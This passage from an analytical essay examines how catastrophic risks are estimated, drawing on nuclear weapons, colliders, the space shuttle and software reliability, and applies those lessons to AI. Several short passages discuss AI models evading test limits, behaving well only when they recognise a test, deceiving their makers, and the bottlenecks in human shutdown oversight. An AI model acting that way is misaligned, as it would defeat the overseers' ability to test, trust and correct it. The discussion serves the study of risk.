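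He decided that a single example can refute someone who is absolutely certain, but hardly anyone is. It might also remind people of many similar cases, such as the panic over violent video games. But the other side can cite tobacco and leaded petrol, which people worried about too little, and nobody has counted which kind of case is more common. An example drawn at random might still be a small piece of evidence, but one that someone went looking for is worth almost nothing. He added in a footnote that even the fears about coffee had some basis, since rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did organise in them.

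Suppose someone searches a hundred technologies for one that went badly wrong. If 5 percent of all technologies do, the search will succeed more than 99 percent of the time, and if 20 percent do, it is practically certain to succeed. Finding an example is therefore weak evidence about which rate is correct. A technology drawn at random is better evidence, because it is four times as likely to have gone badly wrong if the rate is 20 percent. Critics who cite Chernobyl and forecasters who cite vaccines have both searched for their examples. They would learn more from a list compiled for another purpose, such as every reactor ever licensed.

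Alexander's criticism applies less well to an example that shares a cause with the case in dispute. The Bhopal accident was relevant to West Virginia because plants in both places stored the same chemical, and it would have been just as relevant if someone had found it by searching for an accident to cite.

### Whether deep uncertainty is a reason to expect safety

Some people think the future of AI is so uncertain that even a complete record of past technologies could not support a forecast of catastrophe. The economist Tyler Cowen made this case in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), on the blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea what they would lead to. The presses helped bring about the scientific revolution and also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but he thinks anyone replaying history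 would choose to have them. He recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as fairly unlikely. He also suspected that people who argue about the subject for long become too gloomy, because it is easier to describe how a society could be destroyed than how it would hold together.

Cowen still supported work on alignment and had funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme. Much of his case for going ahead was that nobody could choose to keep things as they were, because the long period without radical technological change was ending anyway. He also argued that AI might help with other threats to humanity, and that waiting might mean China built it first. In a conversation he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that those who expect AI to destroy humanity needed a more convincing case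 and were too willing to empower the state over a risk that was far from certain.

Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He looked for a stronger argument in Cowen's essay, came up with three candidates, and tested them on an imaginary case in which a hundred-mile-long alien starship is approaching Earth.

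Cowen might have meant that inventions have almost never threatened to kill everyone, so the base rate is very low. But nobody has a base rate for alien starships, and for AI the answer depends on the comparison. A hundred major inventions since agriculture began have not wiped out humanity, but Alexander said that about a dozen times a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier human ancestor, and each time the earlier one disappeared. Cowen might also have meant that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes, since the aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders. But listing a hundred possibilities doesn't give each a 1 percent chance. If it did, anyone could lower the risk by thinking of more. Or he might have meant that people should treat whatever nobody has proved as having no chance at all. Some doctors reasoned this way early in 2020 about whether the new coronavirus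 could spread between people, and they were wrong.

Alexander is right that uncertainty is not evidence of safety, but his own rule for total ignorance has a similar weakness. He said that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent, and that any other figure needs an argument. The statements "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" cannot all have a 50 percent chance. His estimate of a 33 percent risk came from long thought about AI, not from this rule, and others who have thought about it for as long have reached much lower figures.

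Alexander also did not answer Cowen's claim that keeping things as they were was no longer an option. That claim is about what to permit, so someone could accept Alexander's 33 percent estimate and still favour going ahead if waiting would be even more dangerous. Cowen would then have to compare the two dangers, which is difficult for an agnostic. He was confident that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad and that international cooperation was not available, and both are forecasts.

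Some forecasts are also much easier than others. A commenter who was optimistic about alignment pointed out, in the LessWrong discussion *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn*, that engineers can tell that a reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to civilisation. Similarly, people can examine many arguments about AI accidents without foreseeing the next century, because these arguments concern how a system learns and what its makers can check.

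In September 2026, Cowen was still challenging people worried about AI safety to make predictions that an investor could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, answered that most of the investment advice he had received from such people was optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it had paid off well. Markets are a poor test of extinction forecasts, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings. They could be a better test of forecasts about smaller accidents, which would cost particular companies money.

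### When uncertainty is a reason to expect failure

The distinction in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (Langosco, 2023) between default-success and default-failure systems explains much of this dispute. In a default-success system, accidents are rare and usually need several things to go wrong together. An airliner might crash because the weather was bad, a radio message was unclear and the pilot skipped a checklist item. In a default-failure system, accidents are normal until somebody removes their causes. A new computer program usually crashes the first time it runs, and after the programmer fixes one bug, another is enough to crash it again.

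The four layers of protection that Cappelen and his co-authors described are a default-success case, because any one of them is enough to prevent disaster. If each has a 50 percent chance of working, the chance of disaster is only about 6 percent. If safety instead requires four separate successes, the same 50 percent chances make disaster about 94 percent likely. A pessimist about AI thinks the higher figure is closer to the truth, because developers would have to get the system's aims, its testing and its security all right.

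Langosco imagined Alice, who expects AI to end in catastrophe, and Bob, who tells her that the future is too hard to predict for her to be so confident. The same reply would not reassure a company whose head of security thought its network was almost certainly insecure. If she didn't fully understand the network, that would be one more reason to expect a break-in. Bob would do better to give a concrete reason for hope, such as a way for governments to agree on a delay.

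Doubt about one's own reasoning can still be a reason to move away from an extreme estimate. Langosco described a pessimist whose model of AI gives a 99 percent chance of catastrophe, but who lowers this to 90 percent because the model might have left out unexpected good news, such as tougher regulation. The same doubt would lead an optimist who starts at 0.1 percent to raise that estimate.

One reader replied that technologies made for profit have nearly always turned out well, with rare exceptions such as leaded petrol, so we should presume that AI will succeed by default. Most have turned out well, but many of them failed by default at first. Early aeroplanes often crashed, and designers learned from the crashes. How a system fails at first may matter less than whether people can survive its failures for long enough to fix it. Rohin Shah expects that they can with AI, and his critics doubt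 it.

An early accident is weak evidence about the finished product, because people expect prototypes to fail. A failure in a mature system that engineers thought they had debugged should surprise them much more.

### Whether some systems are bound to have accidents

Debugging may never be enough to prevent accidents in some systems. Perrow developed this idea after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and called such disasters "normal accidents". They occur in systems that are both interactively complex, meaning that parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads before anyone has time to understand it and step in. At Three Mile Island, a small local fault became a crisis while the operators misunderstood what was happening in the reactor. Perrow wrote that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in Understanding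 Society's *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

Adding safety devices may not help, because each one makes the system more complicated. Perrow concluded that some systems with the potential for catastrophe are too dangerous to exist, however hard people try to make them safe. His theory applies to some technologies and not others, so the forecaster can't dismiss it as the truism that accidents happen. But we can know that an accident is inevitable without knowing how often to expect one. A regulator might reasonably permit a system with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident but not one with a 1 in 10 chance, even though an accident is bound to happen eventually in both.

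Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers answered Perrow by studying organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These "high-reliability organisations" had leaders who put safety first, backups for important tasks, constant training and a habit of looking into small failures. The staff closest to a problem could act on it without waiting for permission. As the political scientist Scott Sagan described it, the theory holds that a well-designed organisation can make up for the known weaknesses of the people in it, so it does not assume that people are perfectly rational.

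Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety*. He chose a hard case for Perrow, because if any organisation could be highly reliable, the military should have been. Everyone from the president down wanted to prevent an accident, and the military had plenty of money and could train and discipline its staff in ways that no chemical company could.

He found a long series of near misses that outsiders had not known about. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder. This set off the wrong alarm at an air base in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to their aircraft believing that war might have begun, until an official drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators detected an object near Cuba just as somebody loaded a test tape simulating an attack,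 and they reported a missile on its way to Florida.

Sagan thought luck and individual good sense had done more than the system to prevent disaster. He named three limits on safety: backup devices can share a hidden weakness and fail together, tight coupling lets one failure cause others, and people who want to protect their own part of the organisation don't learn all they could from accidents.

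Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) observed in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the near misses with nuclear weapons documented by Sagan could show either how lucky people were or how well the defences worked. No nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. Perrow's theory puts nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most accident-prone systems and mining among the less dangerous ones, but mining has a much worse record. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how complex some systems were partly from how often they failed, which would make the theory circular.

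Leveson and colleagues also criticised the other side. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake. Its record therefore doesn't show that a good organisation can run a tightly coupled system safely. Leveson and colleagues think the risk depends on the features of a particular design, which engineers can often choose. This seems the most useful conclusion for AI. An agent that can change thousands of computers in a minute is tightly coupled to them, but developers can loosen the coupling by making it wait for approval before each change. Waiting makes the agent slower and less useful, so competition will push developers not to require approval.

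### Whether small accidents predict large ones

Airline records, which cover both small and large accidents, suggest that the small ones do not reliably predict the large ones. If they did, people could measure the danger of a technology before it did much harm. Barnett (1997) reports that in American domestic flying, the rate of accidents and incidents per flight doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while a passenger's risk of death fell to a third of what it had been. Among major American airlines from 1990 to early 1996, he found that those with more incidents had, if anything, slightly lower death rates (a correlation of −0.10). The correlation was −0.34 when he counted only serious accidents, which would be expected to give a better warning.

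The comparison shows that a simple count of small accidents can be a poor guide to the risk of large ones, but not that minor accidents make an airline safer. It covered few airlines and just over six years, and fatal crashes are extremely rare. In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, Barnett and Wang (2000) calculated that someone who took a random American domestic jet flight every day would go about 19,000 years before dying in a crash. An airline's death rate over a few years therefore depends mostly on whether it happened to have a fatal crash.

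The supersonic airliner Concorde had small failures that should have been a warning. In July 2000 one of its tyres burst on the runway and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, pointed out that Concorde tyres had been failing 10 to 100 times as often as those of other airliners, and that more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank, so the first half of the sequence had already happened several times. Concorde flew so seldom that the crash took it from the safest airliner in the world, by deaths per flight, to the most dangerous. Its earlier perfect record was therefore weak evidence that it was safe.

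Minor failures are informative about a possible disaster when they are early steps towards it. A model that gets around the limits on a test, for example, has taken a step towards escaping human control. A chatbot that invents a legal citation has made a real and perhaps expensive mistake, but not one that leads towards escape, and we would learn little about that danger from a thousand such mistakes.

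Studying small failures has greatly reduced harm in aviation and anaesthesia, as Bennett noted in the same volume as Hellman. Both fields have many events to study, and deliberate harm is not much of a problem in either. It is unclear whether either condition holds for an AI system that could recognise what its overseers were looking for.

### Reading a near miss

Safety researchers call a near miss "resilient" if good precautions prevented the accident and "vulnerable" if luck did. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, warns that these labels mostly describe how people see an event, and that people are much more likely to feel reassured than alarmed by a near miss. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argued that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer afterwards. *How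 Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and took more risks.

A better way to interpret an accident is to ask how many safeguards failed. Suppose three barriers stand between a fault and a disaster. Each barrier fails 10 percent of the time if the controls are robust and 50 percent of the time if they are fragile, and faults are equally common in both cases. An analyst who is 90 percent confident that the controls are robust then learns of a fault.

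| What happened | Her confidence afterwards |
|---|---|
| The first barrier stopped it | 94% |
| One barrier failed and the second stopped it | 76% |
| Two barriers failed and the third stopped it | 39% |
| All three failed, and the wind happened to be favourable | 7% |

Nobody was hurt in any of these cases, so a manager who looks only at injuries would treat them alike. But the last case should alarm the analyst as much as the disaster would have, because the wind, not the controls, prevented it.

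The calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, NASA officials took comfort from a second rubber seal behind the first, but the failure of one led to the failure of the other. If all three barriers always failed together, the analyst's confidence would fall only to 64 percent, but even a robust system would let one fault in ten become a disaster, instead of one in a thousand.

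Safeguards are seldom so easy to count. During the Cuban crisis a Soviet submarine captain reportedly ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it. Hellman thought around 25 percent was a reasonable estimate of the chance that they would have used it, since one of the two officers wanted to, but that is very little evidence for a probability. Someone who believed that Soviet officers had good reasons to restrain one another could choose a much lower figure, and would find the same story reassuring.

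People's responses to a near miss also change the risk. In 1968 an American bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air on alert the next day, so earlier crashes of such aircraft became a poor guide to the future. American nuclear regulators responded to some embarrassing near misses by sharply increasing inspections of power plants. Perrow wrote that they cut the inspections back after a senator who had received large donations from the industry threatened to halve their budget.

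## Whether a very small risk can be shown in advance

Inspectors can learn from a near miss, but builders who have to show that a system is safe before anyone uses it have no near misses to study. For a harm as bad as extinction, they must show that the probability is extremely small. They can calculate the probability from what they know about the system, or test the system and count the failures. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, had to calculate, because they feared that the first test might itself cause a disaster.

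### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If a bomb made the air hot enough, fusion in one place might heat the air next to it, and so on around the world. Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division, told the story in a 1991 interview that Horgan printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer called such a reaction a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe worked on the problem and found that the reaction was extremely unlikely.

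Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a detailed version of the argument in August 1946, a year after the Trinity test. They compared the energy that fusion would add to very hot air with the energy that the air's electrons would radiate away. Where they were unsure of the physics, they assumed the more dangerous case, for example that nitrogen nuclei would react practically every time they met at high energy. Even so, at every temperature the air lost energy faster than fusion supplied it. At the worst temperature the margin was only a factor of about 1.6, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and a further radiation effect would widen the margin.

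They did not consider the question closed. The Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they allowed for a distant chance that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. They wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental basis. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the water contains.

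The best-known figure for this risk, three in a million, comes from a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and calculation showed that it was slightly less. Bethe rejected this in 1976, writing, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." When Kent asked Bethe about the number in 2000, he suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up off the top of his head. Kent could find nothing in the 1946 report from which to derive it, but he noted that Compton never seems to have corrected Buck.

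If Compton did mean it, he was willing to accept a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that chance amounts to roughly 7,000 deaths on average.

Bethe and Compton may have been thinking about different things. The calculation compares two rates of energy flow, and if it is correct, the probability of igniting the air is zero. Someone who could not check it still had to allow some probability that Bethe and Konopinski had made a mistake. The mathematician Richard Hamming was in this position at Los Alamos when, shortly before the test, a man asked him to check some arithmetic on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming (1998), in *Mathematics on a Distant Planet*, recalled telling the man that the arithmetic seemed right but that he could not vouch for the formulas describing how nuclei react, since nobody could have done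 experiments at those energies. The man replied that he wanted only the arithmetic checked.

### Whether a collider could destroy the Earth

Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared it would produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary nuclei lack. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract nuclei and convert them into more of itself, and might continue until it had consumed the planet.

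Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied mainly on theory in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. A disaster could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to be dangerous, the lumps had a negative charge, and the collider could make them. The physicists thought each condition unlikely and knew of no plausible reason to expect the last two.

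They also pointed out that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for billions of years. By their estimate, this has produced about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei at the energies of an earlier Brookhaven accelerator without destroying the Moon. They used similar evidence to address the separate fear that a collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state and destroy everything. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in its lifetime. Nature has already produced about 10⁴⁷ comparable ones close enough for us to have felt the effects, so the risk from RHIC could be at most about 2 in 10³⁶.

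Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in the argument from the Moon's survival. A cosmic ray hits the Moon so fast that any strangelet it made would move at almost the speed of light and probably break up. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet made there might be nearly at rest and survive. They calculated that the Moon's survival alone could show only that the risk was below about one in a thousand over five years.

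Dar and colleagues derived a better bound from cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms new stars, and would later destroy the stars in explosions that looked like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so Dar and colleagues concluded that each RHIC collision had less than one chance in 10¹⁹ of producing a dangerous strangelet. With 20 billion collisions a year, the yearly risk would be below two in a billion. Jaffe and colleagues noted a gap in this argument too. A strangelet that decayed after a tiny fraction of a second would vanish before it reached a star, but it might last long enough to do harm on Earth. They considered such assumptions contrived and warned that nobody can set any limit if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics.

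### Kent's objection

Kent accepted that the theoretical case might be enough, but he objected to how reassuring the physicists found their bounds. Over RHIC's planned ten years, the supernova bound comes to two in 100 million. With six billion people then alive, that allows for 120 deaths on average. Kent doubted that any government would have approved the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

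For comparison, Kent used British rules on nuclear waste, which called for efforts to reduce the risk to below one in a million a year, even for accidents that would kill only a handful of people. The rules would require a yearly risk far below one in 10¹⁵ if they were applied consistently to an accident that would kill everyone on Earth. He thought counting future generations could justify a limit ten million times stricter still.

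Two in 100 million is the highest risk consistent with the astronomical evidence, and Kent stressed that the true risk could be zero. He asked only whether that bound would be reassuring by itself, and answered that people should judge it as if the risk were that high. His limit also did not account for what physicists would learn from the experiment. He partly accepted that objection, but replied that benefits could make a risk worth taking without making it negligible.

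Kent was clearly right about some of the mistakes. Jaffe's group had at first described bounds as weak as one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the description after Kent criticised it, but by then, as Kent understood it, the American government had relied partly on the first version to approve the experiment. Dar and his co-authors had written that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. With an annual risk of up to two in a billion, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time could be as high as 63 percent.

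Kent wanted people to agree on an acceptable limit before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it. His companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, recommends having one team make the case for safety and another look for flaws. Scientists usually ignore an idea that has only a 1 percent chance of being right, because science would move slowly if they didn't. But a 1 percent chance of overlooking the end of the world is very high, so habits that work well in research can be wrong for judging this kind of risk.

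### Layers of argument at the LHC

The next collider, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN near Geneva, raised fears that it might make microscopic black holes. Physicists had once answered simply that no accelerator of the time could produce one. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that later work in string theory undermined the assumptions behind this answer. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore built an argument that could still hold if some of its parts failed.

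They began with the theory that very small black holes evaporate almost at once, which nearly all physicists accept. Then they considered what would happen if the theory were wrong. Most black holes from a collider would start with an electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If such black holes were dangerous, the Earth would already be gone. That leaves black holes that lose their charge but don't evaporate, which would be odd because the two processes depend on similar physics.

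Giddings and Mangano examined that case too. How fast such a black hole would grow depends on the distance at which hidden extra dimensions begin to change how gravity behaves. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun has left. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are very dense, but astronomers see many of these stars that are over a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every possible distance. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" and gave no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), however, Mangano mentioned a figure below one in 10⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. The chance of a mistake in their analysis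 is probably much higher than that.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned that doubt into a formula. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they are really giving its probability if their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

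The risk is therefore at least as large as the last term, the chance that the argument is wrong multiplied by the risk if it is wrong. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, and arguments of this quality are wrong one time in a thousand. If the chance of a disaster is one in a thousand when the argument is wrong, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Reducing the reported figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the result, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

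One chance in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of error. Ord and colleagues cited a statistical model of medical research which suggested that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Mistakes can enter through the calculation. A Mars spacecraft was lost because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric. Horgan's account of the atmosphere story misstates Compton's "three in one million" as one in three million, a ninefold error.

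Mistakes can also come from the model. In 1954 the bomb designers at Los Alamos expected their Castle Bravo test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout fatally irradiated a Japanese fisherman. The designers were excellent physicists working on a problem close to the one Konopinski had studied. Sometimes the underlying theory is incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, at a time when nobody knew that radioactivity was warming it.

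The supernova argument in the collider reviews took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 percent chance that something was wrong. After RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a mistake in the reviews that all the experts had missed. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if collisions often destroyed planets, anyone alive to look would find that their own planet had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the error mattered little in the end.

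The hardest term to estimate is the risk if the argument is wrong. An unsound proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous. If Bethe had made a mistake in his algebra, the air would still not have burned. If a mistake in an argument isn't evidence of danger, the estimated risk is what it would have been without the argument. This also answers the objection that the formula would rule out dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove perfectly that dropping one is safe, but nobody had a reason to expect it to end the world, and Ord and colleagues add that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

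Ord and his co-authors were less convincing on the LHC. They supposed, for illustration, that people would accept 1,000 deaths on average and that the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and they thought it overly bold to assume this without further argument. But a physicist could reply that even without the safety report, there was little reason to expect collisions like those in the upper atmosphere to destroy the planet. Ord and his co-authors did agree that independent arguments help. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. They praised Giddings and Mangano for working this way, though an error in the physics could affect every argument that relies on it.

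### What the physicists had that AI developers lack

Homeland Security Newswire admired the discipline of the atmosphere calculation, and that discipline would suit any technology. But the physicists also had laws that others had tested for decades, so they knew how fast hot electrons radiate. Nobody has an equation for the probability that a trained neural network will deceive its makers.

Konopinski's group knew which assumptions made igniting the atmosphere more likely, so they could be cautious by exaggerating every danger. With AI, it is often unclear which assumption is the cautious one. A model that refuses more instructions may be harder to misuse but also harder to correct. Cosmic rays had caused collisions similar to a collider's countless times before anyone built one, and the Moon had survived four billion years of them. There is no comparable record for superintelligent machines.

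AI developers have some advantages over the designers of the atomic bomb. A bomb needs a critical mass, so nobody could try a small one first, whereas a developer can train a small model, copy it, run it thousands of times and examine its internal workings. Computers can now also check very long proofs line by line, which should remove most calculation errors. But a proof about a program shows only that the program satisfies a formal statement. Somebody still has to judge whether that statement matches what people mean by "safe", just as somebody had to judge whether Hamming's correct arithmetic described real nitrogen.

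An argument with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong can reduce a risk by a factor of about a thousand at most. If someone would otherwise put the chance of catastrophe from an AI system at one in 10,000, the argument can lower it to about one in 10 million. For someone who starts at 10 percent, it can lower the chance only to about one in 10,000, which still means 800,000 deaths on average if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. Builders can therefore satisfy the first person far more easily than the second, and the disagreement about priors remains even after both accept the same very good safety argument.

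### What testing can show

Where theory can't supply a probability, builders can test. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is less than 5 percent for some value of p, a run of n successes is good evidence that the true failure rate is lower. Setting

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the system fails less than 1 percent of the time. To show that it fails less than once in a million trials, the tester needs three million successes in a row. If there is one failure along the way, the number rises to about 4.7 million.

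The space shuttle shows how little a short record can prove. According to Price, NASA's managers told the commission investigating the loss of *Challenger* that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. Engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose only one. Before the accident, there had been 24 flights without a loss. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only a risk above about 12 percent, so it could not show which figure was right.

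The space shuttle's flight record eventually showed that the engineers' estimate of the risk was much closer than the managers'. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, or about one in every 68 missions. If the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 per flight was right, the chance of losing at least two was 39 percent. If the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was right, it was about one in a million. This evidence took 30 years and 14 deaths to accumulate, so it could not have informed the decision to make the first launch.

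Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study software reliability, examined the problem for software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Aviation authorities wanted the most critical flight systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show this, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once.

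Littlewood and Strigini also explained why a good record is weaker evidence of future reliability than people expect. If testers knew nothing about a program's reliability beforehand, and it has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is about t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only about even. To be 99 percent confident of the next 1,000, testers would need 99,000 hours without failure, which is more than 11 years.

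Builders could add other evidence, such as the record of similar programs, the care that went into the design, or several versions written by separate teams. Littlewood and Strigini thought all of these helped, but not nearly enough to show that the risk is as low as one in a billion. Separate teams, for example, tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing the wider system so that nobody's life depends on the software being that reliable. An aeroplane with a mechanical backup can tolerate a computer that fails much more often.

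AI developers can run tests far more cheaply than NASA could launch shuttles, and three million trials is manageable for a chatbot. If a failure would do only moderate harm, such testing may be all a regulator needs. Three thousand trials without dangerous advice can show that a customer-service program gives it less than once in a thousand conversations, provided the test conversations resemble real ones.

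That proviso is much harder to meet for a catastrophe. Only trials that resemble the dangerous situation count towards n, so millions of conversations about recipes add almost nothing, and a tester can't give a system a real opportunity to seize power. If the system can recognise a test, the trials also aren't independent, because it might behave well in all of them for the same reason. And a developer who retrains the model has partly changed the system being tested, so some of the earlier successes no longer count. Testing can therefore meet the burden of proof for systems whose worst failures people can survive and correct. For other systems, builders have to combine testing with arguments, which can be wrong, about why the system behaves as it does.

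### How small risks add up

Even a builder who showed that a system was very safe this year would have to think about the years that follow. If the yearly risk is p and stays the same, the chance of at least one disaster in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
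| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Cappelen and colleagues consider periods of a few thousand years, over which even a small yearly risk is a serious difficulty for anyone who relies on human oversight to keep powerful AI in check. To hold the total risk below 5 percent for 3,000 years, the yearly risk would have to stay below about one in 58,000. They doubt that people can make oversight that reliable, because any safety mechanism has bottlenecks. Suppose a detector misses only one dangerous system in a million, but a person then has to decide whether to shut the system down and gets it wrong once in a thousand times. A better detector would barely help, because the person's mistakes cause almost all of the failures.

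The calculation assumes that the risk never falls, however. If it falls fast enough, the total stays small for ever. Suppose the risk is 1 percent in the first year and halves every year after that. The yearly risks then add up to

1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + 0.125% + … = 2%.

The chance that a disaster ever happens is slightly less than 2 percent. Someone who expects people to learn quickly from early failures, or to use well-behaved AI systems to supervise later ones, can believe the total risk is similarly limited without believing that any year is perfectly safe.

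The total chance of disaster depends heavily on how fast the yearly risk falls. If the yearly risk starts at 1 percent and halves only once a decade, the total is about 18 percent. If it instead falls to a half of 1 percent in the second year, a third in the third and a quarter in the fourth, the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit, so disaster is eventually certain. Even so, the total chance is only about 7 percent after 1,000 years, and would take more than 10²⁹ years to reach 50 percent. A risk that stops falling is more worrying in practice. If the yearly risk halves each year until it reaches one in 10,000 and then stays there, most of the danger over the next 1,000 years comes after it stops falling.

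A bottleneck like this could stop the risk from falling, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether people can keep removing bottlenecks. In the example, the overseers could have a second person check each shutdown decision, which would help as long as the two people did not make the same mistakes. They could also have the system shut down automatically, though this would cause more false alarms. Optimists can cite the progress in airline safety, but airline inspectors don't have to keep up with airliners that become more capable every year. If AI systems do become more capable every year, their overseers would have to improve even faster for the yearly risk to fall at all.

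## How nuclear power, medicines and gene research were allowed to proceed

Nuclear power, medicines and gene research are useful cases because each set off a public argument about who should prove what. For each, this section covers what people feared, who had to prove what, what accidents changed, and how the decision to allow it looks now.

### Nuclear power

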